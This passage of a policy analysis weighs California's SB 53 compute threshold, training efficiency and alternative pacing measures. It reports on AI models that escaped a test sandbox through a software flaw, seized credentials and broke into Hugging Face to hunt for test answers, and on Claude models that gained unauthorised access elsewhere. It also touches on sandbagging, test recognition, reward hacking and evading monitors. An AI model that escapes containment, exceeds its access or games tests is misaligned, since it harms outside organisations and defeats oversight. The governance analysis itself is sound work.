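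McCandlish didn't give a total for any model or explain how Anthropic had counted. The counting method could determine whether a model close to the threshold is over it. For example, if a model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and post-train, and generating its synthetic data took another 2 × 10^25, the total including synthetic data would be exactly 10^26. His figure also doesn't appear to cover the experiments that led to each training recipe.

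"Better algorithms" is also a broad term that covers both pretraining and reward design. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell during 2026, so some of the gain almost certainly came from better base models. The disclosure is good evidence that frontier progress can need less training compute than regulators assumed, but it doesn't show how much of that progress came from post-training or from better data.

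### Which models may still be above the line

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the claim is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that the models below the threshold are probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

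Nesov had previously estimated that Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain. His estimates start from what Anthropic charges and what profit it probably makes, which suggest how large a model it could afford to run. They can be checked with the usual formula. If a model has N active parameters and trains on r tokens for each one, then

C ≈ 6 × N × rN = 6rN²

With 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each, his earlier assumptions, this gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. After McCandlish's post, he changed them to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

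6 × 60 × (450 × 10^9)² ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The new estimate is about a quarter of the old one. If it is right, post-training could use up to 37 per cent as much compute as pretraining before the total passed 10^26. Nesov presents both sets of numbers as guesses, and the size of the change shows how little an outsider can tell about a model's compute from its price.

Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores have a similar problem. If Anthropic trains more efficiently than other developers, as McCandlish believes, these estimates will tend to overstate its compute. McCandlish was discussing only models released in 2026, but his figures are a reason to doubt that Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, exceeded 10^26.

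Nesov also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos through distillation during continued pretraining. If so, a model below California's threshold would have gained some of its ability from one that was probably above it. SB 53 would cover Mythos if it exceeded 10^26, but would treat Opus 4.8 as an ordinary foundation model. The EU would probably still presume that Opus 4.8 has systemic risk, because even Nesov's lower estimate is seven times the European threshold.

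In the same discussion, backslashN calls the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, assuming that governments could monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute, more clusters are large enough to do it, and another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier to run than the plan assumes.

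Nesov says the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that pretraining methods discovered since are about three times as efficient. A developer with those methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. On these numbers, SB 53's threshold would cover the first models at that level but could miss later ones that only equal them.

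### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, reports that OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with the models' usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. One of the models was already public and the other was unreleased.

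The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected their isolated test environment to the internet, and used it to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then obtained credentials, took over outside computing resources and entered parts of the company's production systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. It said that most skilled hackers could use the same techniques, but that the models found weaknesses much faster than any human could.

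SB 53 had been in force for six months, and its legislative findings name AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as dangers. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. A company must report an incident only if it involves a frontier model, which is defined by compute, and counts as a "critical safety incident", which is defined mostly by harm. The table compares the hack with the four kinds of incident that qualify.

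| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | How the hack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | The models attacked another company's systems, with no known injuries |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | A cyberattack without human oversight can qualify, but the law defines these risks by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
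| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | The models escaped, with no known injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, and so demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable, because exploiting a software flaw may not count as deceiving the developer |

The fourth kind also excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether the models would escape, so the exclusion might not apply. The company would still have had to decide that its models had used deception and that the risk had materially increased.

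According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying only on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside the rules. If both OpenAI models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, he is right that the company had no duty to report, whatever the harm, but OpenAI hasn't published its training compute. Even if both models were above the threshold, the harm requirement seems enough to explain why the hack wasn't reportable, so a lower compute threshold alone would probably not have changed that.

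SB 1047 supports this reading. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that Newsom should have signed the original, Pho reports. SB 1047 also started from a 10^26 threshold, but it would have required companies to report, before anyone was hurt, events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own initiative. It might have covered the hack if OpenAI's models were large enough.

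After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and it disclosed them on 30 July. If the models involved were below the 10^26 threshold, SB 53 could not have required a report even if someone had been seriously hurt.

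The state still had other ways to act, and in November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can punish a company afterwards, but an incident report could let the state warn other potential victims within days.

### The November recommendations

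On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop stronger safety rules. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the subjects he assigned: mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. Four outside experts, including the law scholar Gillian Hadfield and the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson, advised on the resulting report, which Newsom released on 18 November.

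The report's recommendations would widen the law's scope considerably. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Companies would also undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. SB 53 leaves large developers to write their own frameworks and imposes no duties on companies that have never trained a frontier model.

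Two further recommendations apply directly to the Hugging Face case. The state would expand incident reporting, and companies would need independently verified plans for containing a model and shutting it down. If a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, the state could order an emergency shutdown (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

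Baseline standards for every company would cover both the Claude models below 10^26 and distilled student models. But a state can't afford to have auditors examine every small company's model at every stage. Legislators would probably need tiers, with light duties for everyone and heavier ones for a smaller group, which they would have to define.

None of this is law yet. California bills usually take effect the following January, and Moses points out that anything faster needs a two-thirds vote, a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. A bill from Bonta and state senator Josh Becker, described in Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), takes a different approach to scope and would apply to the five fastest-moving AI labs. It would limit the share of computing power each could devote to self-improvement, and the state's emergency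 services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

Congress could also affect California's threshold. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the act's purposes. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November Representative Lori Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for AI regulation.

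### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic wants California to keep a compute threshold but lower it. When the company backed SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. He can't see their training data, but he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, so it probably has more strong models between 10^25 and 10^26.

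A company's support for a rule that would burden it is modest evidence of good faith. Anthropic already publishes safety reports on its main models, so reporting on more models might add little work. If McCandlish is right about efficiency, the current threshold also treats companies unevenly. A rival that needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP to match a Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25 has duties under SB 53 that Anthropic doesn't have for the equivalent Claude. A 10^25 threshold would remove Anthropic's advantage.

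It would also cover many more models, including at least the 33 on Epoch AI's 2025 list. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary regulation on relatively harmless models. This is a fair concern, because most of the models Epoch AI counted in 2025 are now well behind the frontier.

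Another objection is that state AI rules hurt smaller firms. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, raised this in October 2025, before Anthropic proposed the lower threshold. He accused the company of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering and of driving state laws that were damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

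Amodei's reply is only partly right, because even with the exemption, a frontier developer with little revenue has to publish basic transparency reports and report critical incidents. This hardly matters at present, because few start-ups can afford a 10^26 run. But a 10^25 run costs about a tenth as much, and if legislators lowered the threshold in SB 53's definition to 10^25 without changing anything else, a well-funded start-up could come under the law with a single training run.

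Anthropic's version avoids most of this by applying the lower figure only to large developers. A start-up would have no new duties until its revenue passed $500 million or its own training passed 10^26. Any remaining cost to smaller firms would be indirect, for example if large developers raised their prices to cover compliance. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a lower threshold for everyone than against Anthropic's proposal.

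Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which originally opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. Both leading American developers now support stricter rules in California, which weakens the argument that SB 53 already requires too much of large companies.

A tenfold cut would offset only a year or two of efficiency gains at the rates Epoch AI considers likely, so the threshold would soon be outdated again. The 10^26 figure was already more than three years old when McCandlish published his post.

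The lower threshold would also miss some strong models from the start, such as Kimi K2 and possibly DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A revenue test leaves another gap, because a company with few sales can train or distil a very capable model. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

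## Proposed alternatives to training-compute thresholds

Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would cover more models with the same measure. Other proposals would change what the law measures, either to choose which models to examine or to slow AI development directly.

### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but, because compute is a crude measure, would use them to trigger only fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. More burdensome restrictions would depend on something more precise, such as the test results. American environmental regulators similarly carry out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, most AI law, including rules on discrimination, copyright and liability, wouldn't depend on compute.

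*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly distinguishes between laws that ban companies from deploying certain models and laws that only make them register. A bad proxy can do real damage in a ban, but with registration the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork, and the government learns much more about the field. The paper adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well.

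In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos accept that thresholds are imprecise. They treat fine-tuning, distillation and heavy use of compute at run time as loopholes to close rather than reasons to abandon thresholds.

This defence works well against the complaint that a threshold covers too many models, but less well against the complaint that it covers too few. A company that registers a harmless model loses some staff time, but if a dangerous model stays below the threshold, nobody has to examine it, so the more precise tests may never happen.

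### Hooker's and Caputo's criticisms

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Ansari quotes her view that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She also objected that thresholds ignore many improvements that greatly raise performance without adding training FLOP. Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and they expected post-training to help all models about equally.

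The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Hooker on this point. o3 scored well above GPT-4.5, which had the stronger base model, and GPT-5 did too, very likely with less training compute than GPT-4.5. The change was also fairly quick, with all three models released within a year of the first reasoning model. Heim and Koessler were right that the base model still matters, since LIMO's 817 examples helped Qwen2.5 far more than the older Qwen1.5. Hooker's larger conclusion, that thresholds will fail to reduce risk, is harder to test because laws that use them have only recently taken effect.

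Caputo argued in 2025 that laws tied to the scale of pretraining would lose their effect as companies found other ways to improve models. The gains from reasoning training strengthen that argument. He also cited growing evidence that progress in pretraining was stalling as good text ran short. That claim now looks wrong, at least for OpenAI. Cotra and Denain found that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026.

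The European Commission can designate models below its threshold, but Caputo points out that officials must first know which companies to watch, which gets harder as more companies reach the frontier. He recommends more transparency, closer monitoring of data, inference compute and new algorithms, and more expertise inside government.

Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. As these numbers grow, choosing between raising and lowering a threshold will get harder.

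### Six kinds of proposal

| Proposal | What it measures | Who could check it | Would it catch a gain from post-training data or rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader or weighted compute counts | Training compute plus other compute, with multipliers | Cloud providers for some totals, auditors for the rest | Only if the gain took a lot of compute or came from distillation |
| Duties based on the developer | Revenue or research spending | Financial auditors | Yes at large companies, no at small ones |
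| Capability tests | The finished model's scores | Regulators or outside testers | Yes, if they test the model at its best |
| A limit on pretraining loss | How well the base model predicts text | A third party with a private test text | No |
| Kaplan's added measures | Overall ability, evasion of monitoring, and speed-up of AI research | Outside testers for the first two, people with internal data for the third | Yes |
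| Limits on capability research | The share of compute spent on improving models | Auditors with access to company logs | It would slow such gains but could miss small runs |

### Broader and weighted compute counts

The EU already counts more than the main training run. Pistillo and Villalobos would also give some compute extra weight. They suggest that regulators allow for a saving of up to ten times when a developer builds a model from an earlier one, for example by distillation. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, including pretraining. With the full multiplier, it would count as

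10 × 3.5 × 10^24 = 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

and exceed the European threshold. The 7-billion-parameter student would stay just below it, at roughly 8 × 10^24. Those are sensible results, but a regulator would have to know that the developer had used distillation, which outsiders can't reliably detect.

Their proposal for fine-tuning works poorly for more recent models. They found that fine-tuning improved performance by about 2 per cent once it reached 14.4 per cent of the original training compute, so they advised American regulators to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of that compute. Neither s1's fine-tuning nor DeepSeek's post-training for R1, at about 5.5 per cent of pretraining chip-hours, would have counted.

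They also estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. On that basis, a 10^24 FLOP model used this heavily would count as a 10^26 FLOP model. But the developer may not know how heavily customers will use its model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. It suggests adding a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26 as one possible fix. It also notes that the benefits of inference compute are limited, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much inference compute might waste most of it.

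A law could instead use effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in methods. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency likely improves by a factor of 2 to 50 each year, so the multiplier after two years could be anywhere from 4 to 2,500. Any company near the threshold would have good grounds to challenge the official figure.

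Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. That should keep the number of covered models steadier, but it works only if the best models use nearly as much compute as the largest. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026.

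### Duties based on the developer

A law could apply to every model trained by a company above a certain size. SB 53 has a revenue test, but it applies only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. Without the compute threshold, the law would cover a large developer's models however they were trained, including models used only internally.

Revenue and total research spending are fairly easy to check, because auditors already examine company accounts. Research spending is closer than revenue to what regulators care about, because it includes the experiments that a count of training operations leaves out. A spending test would also burden mainly the companies that can afford it, which Heim and Koessler see as an advantage of compute thresholds.

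Revenue alone would be a poor test, because a large retailer that trains a small shopping assistant could face the same duties as OpenAI. A test based on AI research spending would avoid that, but companies would have a reason to record that research as ordinary product development.

The bigger weakness of a spending threshold is that a small company can build a strong model cheaply once others have done the research. A law that covered only companies spending at least $500 million a year on research would miss a start-up that repeated R1's $294,000 post-training on an open base model. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, which would catch widely used models. But a model has users only after release, so counting them can't help with precautions during training.

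### Capability tests

Testing the finished model can detect a gain in capability regardless of what produced it. California considered a trigger of this kind in 2024. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the May version of SB 1047 covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A later model could have met this standard with much less compute. Legislators replaced the clause before they passed the bill.

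Heim and Koessler would use capability tests only after a first filter, because thorough tests are expensive and come late. They recommend that testers apply fine-tuning and similar techniques themselves to find out what a model can do at its best. The gains from s1's short fine-tuning run show how much this can matter. Test results can also be misleading if a company trains a model to do badly on purpose, or if a model recognises a test and behaves differently.

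Any legal threshold based on a score would have a wide margin of error. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for GPT-4o on its index is 6.5 points wide, equal to almost half a year of progress at 14 points a year. An index also averages many abilities, so a model could be unusually good at hacking without scoring unusually high overall. A law meant to prevent cyberattacks would need specific tests of hacking ability.

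As a practical compromise, a regulator could run a short set of private tests on every major release and examine the models that did well. This would probably have identified R1 and the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it within days. It would still miss unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face hack.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal would restrict training as well as select models for examination. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he asks developers to agree on a first limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits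 would follow.

Loss has an advantage over compute as a threshold measure because it also falls when a developer improves its pretraining data or methods. A company couldn't avoid the limit just by training more efficiently. One METR employee, quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss much better than compute because greater efficiency seems to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

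Anthropic's and OpenAI's published figures aren't comparable, so they can't be used as they stand to set a common limit. Davidmanheim warns that comparing them directly would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. By that comparison, even Claude 1, from 2023, would be far past the range of 0.68 to 0.70 that Pachocki singles out. A fair comparison would use the same text for every company and divide the total loss by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on how a company splits text into tokens.

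Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess the idea for the AI Futures Project in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily, but they worry more about cheating. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite loss on any text containing that letter, because the formula takes the logarithm of a zero probability.

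An auditor would notice that trick, but a developer could try something less extreme. Suppose 1 in 100 tokens in the test text contains a certain symbol, and the developer trains its base model to give each of these tokens a probability of one in a million. Each adds 13.8 to the total loss. If GPT-6.2 Astra's average on the other tokens stayed at 0.761, its loss would be

0.99 × 0.761 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.89

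or nearly the same as GPT-4o's 0.904. A little later training could then teach it to use the symbol again. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that some cases would be unclear. A company might change its training objective for good technical reasons and raise its measured loss as a side effect.

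A limit would also leave companies free to discover better methods that they couldn't yet use in a full training run. If efficiency tripled each year during a two-year limit, a developer could train a model with nine times as much effective compute on the same hardware as soon as the limit ended. Someone might leak or steal the methods before then. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because the delay would give society more time to prepare and companies might lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

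### Kaplan's substitution argument

According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, he welcomes shared measures but thinks a limit on loss alone could make AI development more dangerous. He argues that if a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

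The first step is very plausible. A company that can't improve its base model will look for improvement elsewhere, and OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 suggests the gains could be large.

The second step depends on how well developers design their rewards, since faulty environments encourage reward hacking. Companies that suddenly needed many more environments might check each one less carefully. However, this pressure exists even when there is no limit, because developers already want to expand reinforcement learning as fast as they can.

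Substitution also has limits. Gains from reinforcement learning on a fixed base model should eventually level off, as they did in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, unless better tasks or rewards keep raising the ceiling. Larsen and colleagues are unsure how much more improvement is possible. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build smarter systems despite the limit.

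They still reject the conclusion that a loss limit would do more harm than good. They argue that leaving out post-training makes the proposal incomplete, and that companies could add restrictions once they had agreed on a first one. This answers Kaplan's objection only if those restrictions follow quickly. If a loss limit stood alone for several years, companies would have a strong reason to make the shift he fears. But Pachocki mentioned "other measurements" from the start, so the two scientists may agree more than the exchange suggests.

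Kaplan would track three things alongside loss. One is the finished model's overall ability, and another is its ability to evade monitoring. Testers could measure evasion by telling the model to pursue a forbidden side task while a monitor watches, and counting how often it goes undetected. This would reveal a reward that had taught the model to hide its behaviour, even if the model's benchmark scores stayed the same.

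His remaining measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, is the most closely related to the danger that concerns both scientists, which is AI improving itself without human oversight. It is also the hardest to check. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only place the overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so it couldn't have said with confidence whether a legal limit of 2 had been exceeded. Anthropic's redactions would also have prevented the public from checking any decision.

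Kaplan says these measures could work with a proposal from Dario Amodei, under which a company would wait before using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar rule with a delay of perhaps nine months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 5.7-fold in nine months, so a company whose newest model had a horizon of 27 hours would have to do its AI research with a model whose horizon was about 5 hours. Auditors could easily check when training finished, but they would also have to tell AI research apart from the company's other uses of the model.

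### Limiting the compute used for capability research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regulating how a company divides all its compute, with no need to classify individual models. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish each purpose's share of compute, for example every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the shares. In the paper's illustration, a company without limits uses 66 per cent of its compute to improve its models. With a limit, it uses 20 per cent for that and 51 per cent to serve customers.

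The definition of capability research includes experiments, generating and filtering data, training, and any internal use of AI that helps with these. Most of the compute that a training threshold leaves out would therefore count, including trial runs for a new recipe and the compute a teacher model uses in distillation. Dean and Larsen also count the compute for serving customers when the company later trains on the resulting text. Human work would not count, so a company could still hire more experts to write examples and design rewards.

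The authors don't think simple logging would be enough to verify a slowdown. A company might secretly rent chips elsewhere or describe capability research as something else. With stronger auditing, they believe the error could be kept to about 6 per cent. If a company with 100,000 chips could hide 6 per cent of its compute, then in two weeks it could hide

6,000 × 336 ≈ 2 million chip-hours

This is almost 14 times what DeepSeek used for all post-training of R1-Zero and R1. The scheme could slow a whole research programme considerably, but it couldn't rule out a particular low-compute gain.

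A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as a company buys more chips. Reducing capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of total compute cuts the compute it uses to less than a third. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, capability research would be using as much compute as before in about 16 months.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a much stricter division, with perhaps 70 per cent of compute for outside customers, 25 per cent for safety research and 5 per cent for everything else. To avoid disputes over what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would discourage them from using it for work they wanted to hide from rivals. The government would measure capabilities with an index that included private tests, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

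In the long run, Lifland and colleagues would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company, and the law might require it to stay below 1 per cent per month. A constant risk at that level would add up to more than 11 per cent over a year, so the example is far from cautious. Heim and Koessler agree that risk is the ideal measure but consider current estimates too immature to decide what a company must do. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective and that an incompetent or hostile government could misuse them.

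### Agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters

An international agreement needs something that governments can check in one another's territory. Large computing clusters are a natural choice because they need thousands of scarce chips and a lot of power. If training takes less compute, the agreement has to cover smaller clusters. A chip rated at 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

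| Training compute | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 |

If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell tenfold a year, the number of chips required would drop from 32,000 to 320 in two years. Inspectors might be able to find every site with 32,000 chips, but far more organisations could assemble 320. A developer could also use fewer chips and run them for longer.

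Post-training runs can be smaller still. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 10^22 FLOP. At 10 per cent of rated speed, which is realistic for this kind of training, about 13 chips could complete it in 90 days. Inspectors would be very unlikely to find such a run. Even at a large site, they might struggle to recognise reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers.

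These small runs need a strong base model or teacher, which someone has to train first. An agreement that monitored large clusters could therefore still control the supply of new models of this kind. It would also have to protect those models, since other developers could distil or reuse them. Once a strong model's weights have been published or stolen, monitoring large clusters can't stop others from improving it. Security and release decisions therefore become a more important part of any agreement when post-training takes less compute.

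Finding new methods may also still require large amounts of compute. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan stresses compute may still be the most important resource in AI research. A hidden project with 320 chips could copy a known method, but it couldn't run the experiments that large developers use to find new ones. Governments could therefore slow the discovery of new methods by limiting total research compute at large sites, even if no single training run there was very big.

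How much time this would buy depends on how far the methods already discovered spread. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. A limit on training alone would do less, because companies could keep finding better methods, and any leak would let smaller clusters use them. Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, so its inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters as research continued.
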